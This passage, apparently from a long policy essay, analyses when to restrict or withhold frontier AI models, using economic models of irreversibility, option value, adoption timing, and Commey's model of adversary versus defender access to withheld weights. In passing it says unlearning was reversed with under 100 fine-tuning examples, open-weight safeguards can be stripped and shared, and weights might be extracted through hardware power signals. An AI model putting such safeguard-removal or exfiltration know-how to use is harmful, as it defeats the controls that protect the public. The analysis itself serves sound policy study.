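Announcing a restriction in advance carries a different risk, which the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn called the green paradox. An oil producer who expects a heavy tax in ten years has a reason to sell more oil now. Suppose competing producers have 100 barrels between them to sell over two years, pumping costs nothing, and they don't mind which year they are paid in. The price each year is 100 minus the number of barrels sold. Without a tax, they sell 50 barrels each year at a price of 50. If the government announces a tax of 20 per barrel for the second year only, they sell 60 barrels in the first year and 40 in the second, because they then earn 40 per barrel after tax in both years. The tax moves some of the pollution to the first year without reducing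 the total.

Real producers cannot always pump faster, and they have costs, so a high enough tax would leave some oil in the ground. Developing the replacement first doesn't avoid the problem either, because producers who expect cheap clean energy to ruin their future market have the same reason to sell early. Luo and colleagues' estimates probably leave this effect out, because their model solves each five-year step without accounting for later steps.

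### Who would support a later restriction on AI?

There is much less evidence about AI, but leading companies have disagreed about at least one proposed restriction. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, while Anthropic told him that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. Their positions on one bill do not show whether funding safer systems would change any company's position, so what follows is conjecture based on climate policy.

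If governments funded safer AI now, a later restriction would most clearly benefit companies that sell guardrails, independent audits or narrow tools, because it would bring them customers. Developers that already met the standard would also gain, since their rivals would have to catch up. But while solar companies don't usually own coal mines, the same AI company often sells both the riskier model and the safer one. Subsidizing that company may improve its safer product without giving it any reason to want the riskier one restricted.

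The German example suggests funding organisations outside the leading companies. A nonprofit such as Bengio's LawZero could supply the technology and argue for a restriction, but it would have no sales at stake. Governments would do more to create businesses with sales to protect if they promised to buy systems that meet a set standard, as Forethought proposes. Those businesses might then lobby for a law that requires their own kind of guardrail, even after someone invents a better one.

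While safer alternatives are being developed, more people would come to depend on the riskier systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the companies that would gain from a restriction start with one tenth of the political weight of those that would lose, and that their weight doubles every year. If the losing side's weight grows by 50 percent a year, the two sides are equal after about eight years. If it also doubles every year, the gaining side stays at one tenth. Developing replacements first builds support only if the safer industry grows faster than dependence on the risky one, and fast growth in the use of AI makes that doubtful.

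The green paradox applies to AI only loosely, because answering questions today doesn't reduce how many a model can answer later. Announcing a restriction could still prompt developers to rush to finish a large training run before it takes effect, or users to download an open-weight model while they still can. Legislators could reduce the incentive to rush by applying the rule to existing models, but that would take away tools people use. Withholding an unreleased model arouses less opposition, because nobody outside the developer has built a business on it yet.

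## How does the impossibility of recall change the choice?

Besides arousing less opposition, withholding a model leaves its developer free to release it later. Releasing it can be harder to undo. A provider can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but nobody can recall an open-weight one. Economists have studied choices in which only one option is easy to undo since the 1970s, starting with environmental decisions.

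### The value of waiting to learn

A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still dam it next year, but once it builds the dam, it cannot get the old valley back. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by the French economist Claude Henry in the same year showed that this gives waiting an extra value if the benefits are uncertain and people will know more about them later. The usual comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out this extra value.

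Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning in two periods. A planner can develop the land now or later, cannot undo the development, and learns the true benefits at the start of the second period. A planner who has waited can then choose whichever use turns out better. The gain from this is the option value:

option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]),

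where *D* and *P* are the second-period benefits of developing and preserving, and E is an average over the possible outcomes as they look from the first period. It is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as someone who chooses beforehand. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

The same reasoning applies to an AI model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a released model earns 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it has a dangerous capability, which will cause a loss of 100 in the second period if the model is still available. Just before the second period, the developer learns whether the model has this capability.

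| Choice in the first period | First period | Second period if safe | Second period if dangerous | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, with recall possible | 10 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Release, with no recall | 10 | 10 | −90 | 0 |

Losing the ability to recall changes release from the best choice to the worst. Waiting is valuable only because of the information it provides. A developer that waited and learned nothing would expect a result of −10 from releasing in the second period (10 minus 0.2 × 100), so it would never release and would earn nothing.

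This also means that waiting loses its value if the danger shows up only when people use the model. At a probability of 0.2, a wait that brings no information is worth 0, the same as irrevocable release. At 0.15, irrevocable release is worth 5, a wait that brings information is worth 8.5, and a wait that brings none is still worth 0. So at 0.15 the developer should wait if waiting brings information and release if it doesn't, although the danger is the same. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance.

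A developer can avoid this problem by hosting the model before publishing its weights, learning from how people use it while the developer can still withdraw access. But the figure of 18 depends on the provider noticing the danger before the damage happens and on nobody having stolen the weights.

Option value may also be small compared with the other uncertainties. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation, but estimating the forest's ordinary benefits correctly mattered much more. Similarly, the choice about the AI model depends more on whether 0.2 and 100 are roughly right. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that irreversibility justifies extra caution in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

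### How fast to adopt a technology that may be dangerous

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend the idea to a technology that could spread through a whole economy. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may eventually cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Their example is chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even once they are known to harm learning. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities.

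In simplified form, a sector should switch once

*G* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*.

Here *G* is the extra output from switching now, *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, *η* is the probability that the sector gets stuck, and *L* is the long-run loss from being stuck. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so the least dangerous sectors switch first and the others follow.

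Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial disaster probability of 20 percent, an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming, and a one-in-two chance of getting stuck. Multiplying 0.2 by the yearly rate of 1/20 and by 1/2 gives 0.005, so a sector should switch only if its yearly gain is more than half a percent of the damage from being stuck. After 20 years without a disaster, the disaster probability *μ* falls to about 8 percent and the required gain to about 0.2 percent of the damage. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

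If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60. By the paper's formula, the first sectors switch after about 18 years at 2.6 percent and 9 years at 3.8 percent, so faster improvement makes adoption start earlier but finish later. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse. It also makes the distant future count for more, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

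Companies will adopt a technology too early if they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for instance, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can do better than leaving companies alone if it bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen far enough, and lets the others adopt it freely.

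The case for delay depends heavily on how people learn about the technology. In this model, they learn at the same rate whether every sector uses it or none does, so waiting does not slow learning. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, and accept that early use might teach people more or might add to the danger.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the probability of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it. He compares this with learning in a laboratory, where discovery doesn't depend on adoption. In the table, an optimist is a planner who expects the benefits to exceed the harm, and a pessimist expects the reverse. Each entry shows how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption.

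| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt sooner | Optimist delays, pessimist may adopt sooner |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimist delays, pessimist does not change |

The pessimist's entry in the first row is surprising because this planner would never adopt without a chance to learn. But adopting a little may bring reassuring news that makes wider adoption worthwhile, even though the planner cannot undo the first step.

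Releasing a model to only some users at first can bring little gain. In the worked example, suppose the developer irrevocably releases the model to a share of users, then to everyone else in the second period if no danger appears. Suppose also that the possible loss is proportional to the initial share, and that the chance of discovering the danger equals that share. The best share is about 78 percent, and the plan is then worth only 0.9, compared with 0 for releasing to everybody or to nobody. An open-weight developer cannot limit its release this way because it has no control over how many people copy the files.

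Small tests look better when a product can be recalled. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans argued for small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) turn the idea into a rule for regulators in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, developers are more optimistic than everyone else and the regulator cannot see developers' beliefs, so a tax on expected harm gives the wrong incentives. The regulator does better to either allow release or require a test on a limited group and use the results to decide between general release and withdrawal. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* cites Project Glasswing as a test of this kind.

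Their second stage works only if someone can still withdraw the product, so it suits hosted models. It also requires a test group that includes the people who would cause the harm. Giving a model to vetted defenders shows how many flaws it finds, but reveals little about what criminals would do with it.

Economic models also bear on whether to invest in the replacement at all. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, considers two competing versions of a technology whose harms people discover only through use. When the leading version proves harmful, it can be worth increasing research on it, because an improved version may be worth using despite the harm. He also finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than banning a technology beforehand. But in his model, users can switch versions freely in each period, and the harm is never more than twice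 the value of a single research advance. Neither condition holds for a capability that nobody can recall and that might cause a catastrophe, and a company could not pay for such a catastrophe afterwards.

In his paper on adoption, Gans recommends funding several different AI designs, even if one dominates the market. The leading design may be so far ahead by the time its harms emerge that switching would cost too much. This happened with nuclear power, where military requirements shaped the early choice of reactor and other designs fell behind. This risk is a reason to start work on a replacement early, even when the restriction comes first.

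### When an AI capability becomes hard to take back

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI if they later decided to, and sorts them by how easily people could reverse them. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its proposal for a Halt. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, help build another model that could, or be modified to do either.

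| How reversible | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or methods that get more out of a model by running it longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can keep itself running without people |
| Difficult | Chips that governments cannot trace; new chip production that they cannot trace; training spread across many small sites; failure of limits on research; public dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power between states |
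| Reversible | Tampering with the monitoring of chips; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

Everything in the top row is knowledge or software, which people can copy, and most of the bottom row is political. The classification is Barnett's judgement, and it applies to a strict international limit on training, enforced by controlling chips. He says many of the measures he discusses matter less to a government that would accept less assurance.

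Control first gets harder once a model has been trained. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors can concentrate on a small number of huge data centres before training, but afterwards they would have to watch every small cluster that might run a copy.

Deleting the model would not solve this, because the developer could not prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy. Barnett gives several reasons:

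- The files are small. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.
- Training makes many copies anyway. The model runs on many chips at once, and developers save versions of it along the way.
- Tamper-proof records of the training run might not help, because someone could extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use.
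- The developer may want to keep a copy, and can get at the hardware more easily than any thief.

There is still no reliable way to verify deletion. Actual deletion still reduces the risk of theft, but it doesn't give other countries grounds to relax, because they can't confirm it.

Theft is the next stage, and it can happen to an unreleased model. If a small group has the weights, the authorities may be able to stop the weights from spreading, though they would struggle to confirm that no other copies exist. In the worked example, suppose thieves take the withheld model with probability *s* and cause the loss of 100 if it is dangerous. Waiting is then worth 8 − 20*s*, which is negative if the chance of theft is above 40 percent. In that case, the developer would have done better not to train the model.

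A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over all use of the model. Barnett thinks a dangerous open-weight model would very probably run on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, so preventing its use could be effectively impossible. A developer can recall a hosted model, but only in part. After a shutdown, users still know about the software flaws it found and have the code it wrote, and competitors may have trained models on its answers.

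Even a hosted model becomes hard to withdraw once businesses and armed forces rely on it. The provider can still switch it off, but the immediate disruption would be very visible. Barnett would therefore let people keep using existing models during a halt, unless those models are catastrophically dangerous.

A limit on training also weakens with time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep blocking models of the same ability, a government would have to lower its limit tenfold about every two years at the low estimate, or about every seven months at the high one. It would eventually be regulating ordinary computers unless it also restricted research.

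### Removing a capability before release

A company that finds a problem in a hosted model can add a filter the next day, but it can't change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it, and an attacker will keep the old one. Safeguards outside the model, such as the classifiers that screen requests to Fable, don't help either, because anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave them out. The developer therefore has to make sure before release that the weights lack any capability it wants to keep from the public.

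Developers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering the training data, leaving out documents on a subject such as weapons. They have also trained finished models to lose what they have learned, which researchers call unlearning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed both methods in *International AI Safety Report* and found evidence that filtering protects open-weight models more robustly than other methods do. Researchers had reversed unlearning by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples. A related technique suppresses a concept such as violence in the model's internal processing, but people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often undo that too.

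As of mid-2026, attackers still found filtering the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model, and reliable unlearning remained a research goal.

Filtering also has limits, because training datasets are so large that developers can hardly be sure of finding every harmful document. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as help with building a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. That helps in the catastrophic cases, but a user who has the documents that were filtered out can still give them to the model. Filtering also offers little for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, because removing its ability to attack software would also remove much of its ability to write software.

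A developer can decide whether to use unlearning after testing the finished model, but has to decide on filtering, the sturdier method, before training, when it can only guess what the model will be able to do. Correcting a wrong guess means paying for another training run.

Successfully removing a dangerous ability from a model can make an irrevocable release worthwhile. If removal cuts the probability of danger in the worked example from 0.2 to 0.05, releasing the weights is worth 15 and waiting is worth 9.5. But if attackers can easily restore the ability, the probability returns to 0.2 and the release is worth nothing. Developers should therefore measure the danger after a skilled team has tried to restore the ability. A filtered model that passes this test is also a safer alternative to the full one, so the replacement is available as soon as the restriction takes effect.

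### Can a restriction be irreversible too?

Opponents of early restriction can also appeal to irreversibility. The OECD observes that climate policy involves two irreversibilities, because a government that acts now cannot recover what it spends and a government that waits cannot undo the warming. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, adds that the term is poorly defined, since time runs in one direction and any loss is in some sense irreversible. It is more useful to compare how large each loss could be and how hard it would be to make up for later. Nobody seems to have measured this for restrictions on AI, so the case has to rest on reasoning.

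Defensive work is probably the clearest example. While a company withholds a model that finds software flaws, software maintainers can't use it. If withholding the model doesn't change when attackers get a similar one, the maintainers lose time they can't recover. In the worked example, waiting is still better than irrevocable release as long as this loss is less than 8. The company can also avoid the loss by giving defenders early access while keeping the weights to itself.

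Withholding a model can also concentrate power. Its developer can still use it to make money, gain influence or build a stronger successor while others can't use it. That advantage could outlast the restriction, especially if AI speeds up AI research as much as Forethought fears. A ban on training would avoid this problem if it also bound the leading developers and governments.

Controls can also outlast their purpose. Winter and Bullock warn that a government that acts too early may lock in badly designed rules. The ban on superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill has no end date. Barnett's plan would have governments track chips and perhaps regularly interview AI researchers about their work. Officials might keep these powers after the danger has passed.

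These are real costs, but people can usually reverse a restriction more easily than a release. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models, for example, lasted less than three weeks. A treaty with its own inspectors would take far longer to unwind, but states could do it. No government can bring back files that thousands of people have downloaded. A restriction is harder to reverse if it gives one company or country lasting power over everyone else, because the people who would have to end it would be the ones who benefit.

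### When restricting first helps, and when it comes too late

Irreversibility favors restricting first when nobody can undo the next step, the possible loss is large compared with the benefit of going ahead now, and people can learn about the danger without taking that step. A company about to publish the weights of a leading model is usually in this position. Before publishing, it can test the model, let outsiders try to misuse it, or host it for some months. Hosting is often better than withholding the model completely, as the gap between 18 and 8 in the worked example suggests. The exception is a danger so quick or so large that a single misuse could cause the loss before the company shuts the model down.

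If a developer would learn nothing from waiting and testing, a delay needs some other purpose, such as building defences or developing a version without the dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer will face the same decision later.

Restriction comes too late to prevent access once people can download an equally capable model from someone else. There may be little time to act before then. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in 2025, and by mid-2026 the gap on common benchmarks appeared to be 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. Once an equal model is available, a company that withholds its own weights mostly affects people who would have used them lawfully, and governments can do more good by repairing software, screening orders for dangerous materials and preparing for attacks. A restriction may still be worth having if the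 copies in circulation are weaker, or if using them takes skills few people have.

This point is hard to recognise in advance. Barnett argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model exists what it will be able to do, so governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal. But this reasoning applies equally in any year, so it doesn't show how much a government should give up. It is enough to justify measures that require giving up little, such as tracing chips, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and opening talks between the United States and China, all of which Barnett recommends. A government would also need an estimate of the danger to justify a halt.

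## Whom does withholding a model delay?

Developers often withhold a dangerous model to gain time, for instance so that defenders can repair software before criminals get a tool that finds its flaws. This helps only if withholding delays the criminals. An intelligence agency may steal the weights or switch to a foreign rival's model within months, while the volunteers who maintain a widely used program keep waiting for access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) formalizes this worry in a mathematical model of what each group gains or loses from the wait.

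### Three groups and four ways to release

The model concerns a developer that already has a capability useful for both attack and defence. It divides the people who might use that capability into three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the money and skill to find another route when a developer refuses them access.
- Opportunistic misusers have little of either. They act mainly when a capable tool is cheap and easy to get, so a public release increases their number.
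- Distributed defenders are the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect software. Together they cover more than one large team could, because they know different programs, languages and local systems.

The developer commits to one of four policies. Under controlled access, it hosts the model or admits users individually. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the weights first, and the public gets them later on a set date. The developer can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with hardly any.

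Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the safeguards discourage only opportunists. In the paper's baseline, they prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse. They also hinder legitimate work, reducing the model's value to defenders by 13 percent.

### How a restriction can favour adversaries

Under controlled access, each group waits a random time for a comparable capability. The chance of getting one stays constant from year to year, at a rate *λ*, so the average wait is 1/*λ* years. In the baseline, the rate is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years.

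A group's rate is the sum of the rates for its routes, which include theft, leaks, a rival's release, and distillation (training a new model on the old one's answers). If theft contributes 0.2 to the adversaries' rate of 0.95, perfect security against theft would cut their rate to 0.75, close to that of the defenders.

Access now is worth more than access later, and the discount rate *ρ* sets how much more. At the baseline value of 0.35, access a year from now counts for about 70 percent as much as access today. A group that gets the capability at time *T* and keeps it has discounted access of e<sup>−*ρT*</sup>/*ρ*. When the wait has a constant rate *λ*, the average of e<sup>−*ρT*</sup> is *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*), so

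discounted access = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

The formula gives 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09, for adversaries and 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90, for defenders, a gap of about 0.18 in the adversaries' favour. Its value always rises with *λ*, so a restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find fallbacks faster.

The restriction still delays both groups. Having the capability from the first day would have a value of 1/0.35, or about 2.86, so controlled access reduces its value by 0.77 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on what each group would have done with the lost time.

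Some routes are also open to everyone. When DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, attackers and defenders could download the same files. If such releases added 2 to both baseline rates, discounted access would be 2.55 for adversaries and 2.53 for defenders. The gap would almost disappear, and withholding the original model would hardly delay either group.

### What an immediate release adds

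A policymaker may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. The probability that a group is still waiting for the capability after *t* years is e<sup>−*λt*</sup>. If the capability is worth *q* to that group, releasing it today raises the group's expected benefit at that date by *q* × e<sup>−*λt*</sup>. When the capability is equally useful to everyone, release adds most for whoever would have waited longest.

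In the baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries, with a *q* of 1.10 against 0.95 for defenders. With these values, release helps adversaries more than defenders over any period shorter than about seven months, and helps defenders more over longer periods. The table compares the baseline with two of Commey's counterexamples at one year.

| Case | Adversaries' rate and *q* | Defenders' rate and *q* | Added to adversaries | Added to defenders |
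|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.95 and 1.10 | 0.70 and 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Defenders find fallbacks faster | 0.2 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Capability far more useful for attack | 2 and 5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the last row, adversaries find a fallback four times as fast as defenders do, but release still helps adversaries more than defenders. So a developer cannot justify release just by showing that its strongest opponents would soon have the capability anyway.

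Opportunists have hardly any other way to get the capability, so their rate of acquiring it without release is close to zero, and release gives them nearly its full value whenever it happens. Release can therefore narrow the gap between powerful and ordinary users while increasing the total amount of dangerous capability in circulation.

### The speed at which release overtakes control

Commey uses a simple version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to capability, to find the point where open release becomes better than controlled access. Let *H* be the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the AI model from today. Let *R* be the net value of release's other effects: wider benefits and stronger defence, minus opportunistic misuse and permanent losses.

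Adversaries would have got a comparable capability eventually, so release is responsible only for the harm they do in the meantime, which is *H* × *ρ*/(*λ* + *ρ*). Release is better when *R* exceeds that amount. Rearranged, the adversaries' rate has to be above

*λ*\* = *ρ* × (*H*/*R* − 1).

If *R* is a quarter of *H*, the threshold is 1.05, so release is better if adversaries would wait less than about eleven months on average. If *R* is a tenth of *H*, the threshold is 3.15, so release is better only if the average wait would be under four months. If defenders achieve more when many of them take part, *R* is higher, which usually lowers the threshold.

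There may be no threshold at which adversaries' speed changes whether control or release is better. If opportunistic misuse and permanent losses outweigh the benefits of release, control is better even when a hostile state already has an equivalent model and would gain nothing new. If the benefits exceed those losses by more than the harm adversaries would do with the capability, release is better even when they would otherwise never get it.

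### The best policy in 2,048 cases

The full comparison of four policies assumes that harm grows faster than capability, so a large lead for attackers does disproportionate damage. At the baseline, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, close to the paper's two-year maximum. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, but it does show that the gap in access alone does little to determine the best policy. Adversaries find fallbacks faster than defenders at the baseline, yet the best policy in the model is still to keep the weights from the public for most of two years.

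The paper then recalculates the result for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread fairly evenly across a chosen range for each input. It repeats this with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of cases where it is best, main ranges | Share, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
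| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrow ranges, controlled access is best in only 7.7 percent of cases and minimally restricted weights are best in 0.5 percent. Widening the ranges quadruples the share for controlled access, although nothing about the world has changed.

Each share measures how many of the 2,048 combinations chosen by the author favour a policy. It is not a probability, because nobody has estimated how likely any combination is. An author who thought severe misuse more plausible would choose different combinations, and control would be best in more of them. The defender-first window is best in 642 cases, but in 118 of them it is nearly tied, leading by less than 0.01.

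The patterns within the main ranges are more informative. The next table shows how often controlled access is best when an input is in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which adversaries find fallbacks | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Wider benefits of release | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Permanent losses caused by controlled access itself | 25.8% | 12.7% |

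The result depends far more on opportunistic misuse than on the speed of sophisticated adversaries. An argument about release that considers only what hostile states can already do leaves out opportunistic misusers, who matter most here.

### What nobody has measured

Every number in the baseline is an illustration, including the two rates and the discount rate. Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would need and that remain unmeasured:

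- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate fallback by any route
- how long defenders of different kinds take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into protection that is tested and in place
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra defence wider participation produces, and whether capability turns into attack more cheaply than into protection
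- how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, as they did when the company Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026.

The closest available figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The 2026 gap is not necessarily an average wait. If it were, the rate would be roughly 1.7 to 3 a year, well above the paper's 0.95 for adversaries.

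But a particular group's wait can differ from the gap between release dates, because the group also needs the hardware to run the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A state agency can arrange that much more easily than a small hospital can. A well-funded attacker may therefore be able to use a released model long before a poorly funded defender can.

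Whether a fallback is adequate also depends on the task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test on 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did better than the previous leading open-weight model but could not complete the hardest stages, and the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, far above Kimi K3. Withholding a stronger model therefore still delays someone who needs help with the hardest stages, but not someone who needs help only with easier attacks, since Kimi K3's safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor attacks. Commey's model treats access as all or nothing, so it would need a separate rate for each task.

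### Marginal risk and its critics

The model makes one part of an older argument more precise. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that people should judge an open-weight model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology. A model that only repeats biology found on Wikipedia, for instance, adds little. They said an analyst should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, find evidence of what open models add, ask how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they examined left out at least part of this.

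"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found that open models added considerable risk in the case of sexual images made of real people without consent, because people were already fine-tuning open image models for this purpose and defences were weak. It found that they added little risk in the case of automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had other tools and there was no evidence that any had succeeded with an open model.

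This second finding depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The finding was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it is weak evidence about an open-weight equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview. Kapoor and colleagues had expected such assessments to change as models and defences improved. They also said that their method could not weigh risks against benefits or account for unforeseen dangers.

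Commey also asks who gains the extra capability. A release might add almost nothing for intelligence agencies and a great deal for opportunists, and a single figure for marginal risk would not show the difference.

Critics object more to the baseline, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* called this standard a moving target, and noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests. If, hypothetically, each of twelve releases added 5 percent to the previous level of risk, each increase would look small, but total risk would rise by 80 percent.

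Bengio and colleagues therefore wanted companies or regulators to set a tolerable level of risk before measuring marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning that small increases add up, and says that marginal risk is hard to estimate. Another remedy is to state the baseline clearly. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about whether they compared a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Only the second comparison allows the baseline to rise with each release.

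The same reasoning can weaken the safeguards on closed models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies at the time let the companies relax their safeguards if a rival had released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, though OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival.

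Releasing a risky model when a rival already offers a similar one leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold, especially the last. Accidents also tend to increase as more people use risky models, whoever makes them. A rival's risky model therefore doesn't justify weaker precautions, just as a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline take fewer precautions because a competitor has more crashes.

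*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the concept of marginal risk excuses people who ought to be coordinating. One commenter imagined developers who each have an 80 percent chance of building superintelligence, which, if built, has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. The chance of extinction is 86.4 percent with two developers and 89.3 percent with three. The third developer could call its marginal risk small because it adds less than 3 percentage points, though no sane person would accept a total risk that high.

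Developers still use the concept, sometimes alongside fixed limits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends the most demanding tests for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones and lighter checks for models well behind them. It also recommends suspending any release that crosses a red line and having developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. This partly meets what Bengio and colleagues asked for, though developers would still do much of the judging.

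Commey's release threshold has a version of the moving-target problem, because it treats the adversaries' rate as fixed when that rate depends partly on what other developers release. If one company publishes its weights because adversaries would soon have found a fallback, its model becomes a fallback for the next company's model and makes that company's threshold easier to pass. Even if every company applied the formula correctly, together they could release far more than any of them would have chosen alone.

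### What a model of access leaves out

The three groups affect each other more than the model allows. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't have to remove safeguards themselves, because a skilled team can do it once and publish the result for anyone to download. If that happens quickly, safeguards will prevent much less than 62 percent of opportunistic misuse. That would weaken the argument for safeguarded open weights, which are best in more of the 2,048 cases than any other policy.

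The developer also commits to a policy at the start and never learns anything that could change its mind. This removes the option value of waiting, which was the main reason to withhold an AI model that nobody could recall after release. The analysis also leaves out how a company would actually choose. Commey notes that a company that earns subscription revenue from controlled access may restrict more than is good for society, while one that wants its model to become an industry standard may release too much.

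The most important omission is catastrophe. The paper represents permanent harm from release as a one-time loss set by the analyst. At the baseline this loss is 0.38 for safeguarded open weights and zero for controlled access, and even the widest ranges stop at 0.90 for each. Raising the first figure to about 0.73 is enough to put controlled access ahead of immediate safeguarded release at the baseline. At 1.2, roughly three times the original value, controlled access also beats a defender-first window of any length the paper considers. People who think a released model could kill millions would enter a much larger number, and controlled access would then rank first in the paper's model however fast adversaries could find a fallback.

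The loss that withholding a model can prevent depends on how close other developers are to releasing an equally dangerous one. If another developer is about to publish such a model, withholding this one may postpone a catastrophe by only a few months, and the loss from releasing it is the value of those months. If nobody else is close, the loss is the whole catastrophe. Counting the whole catastrophe in both cases overstates what withholding can prevent when another developer is close.

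## Where do users go when an AI system is restricted?

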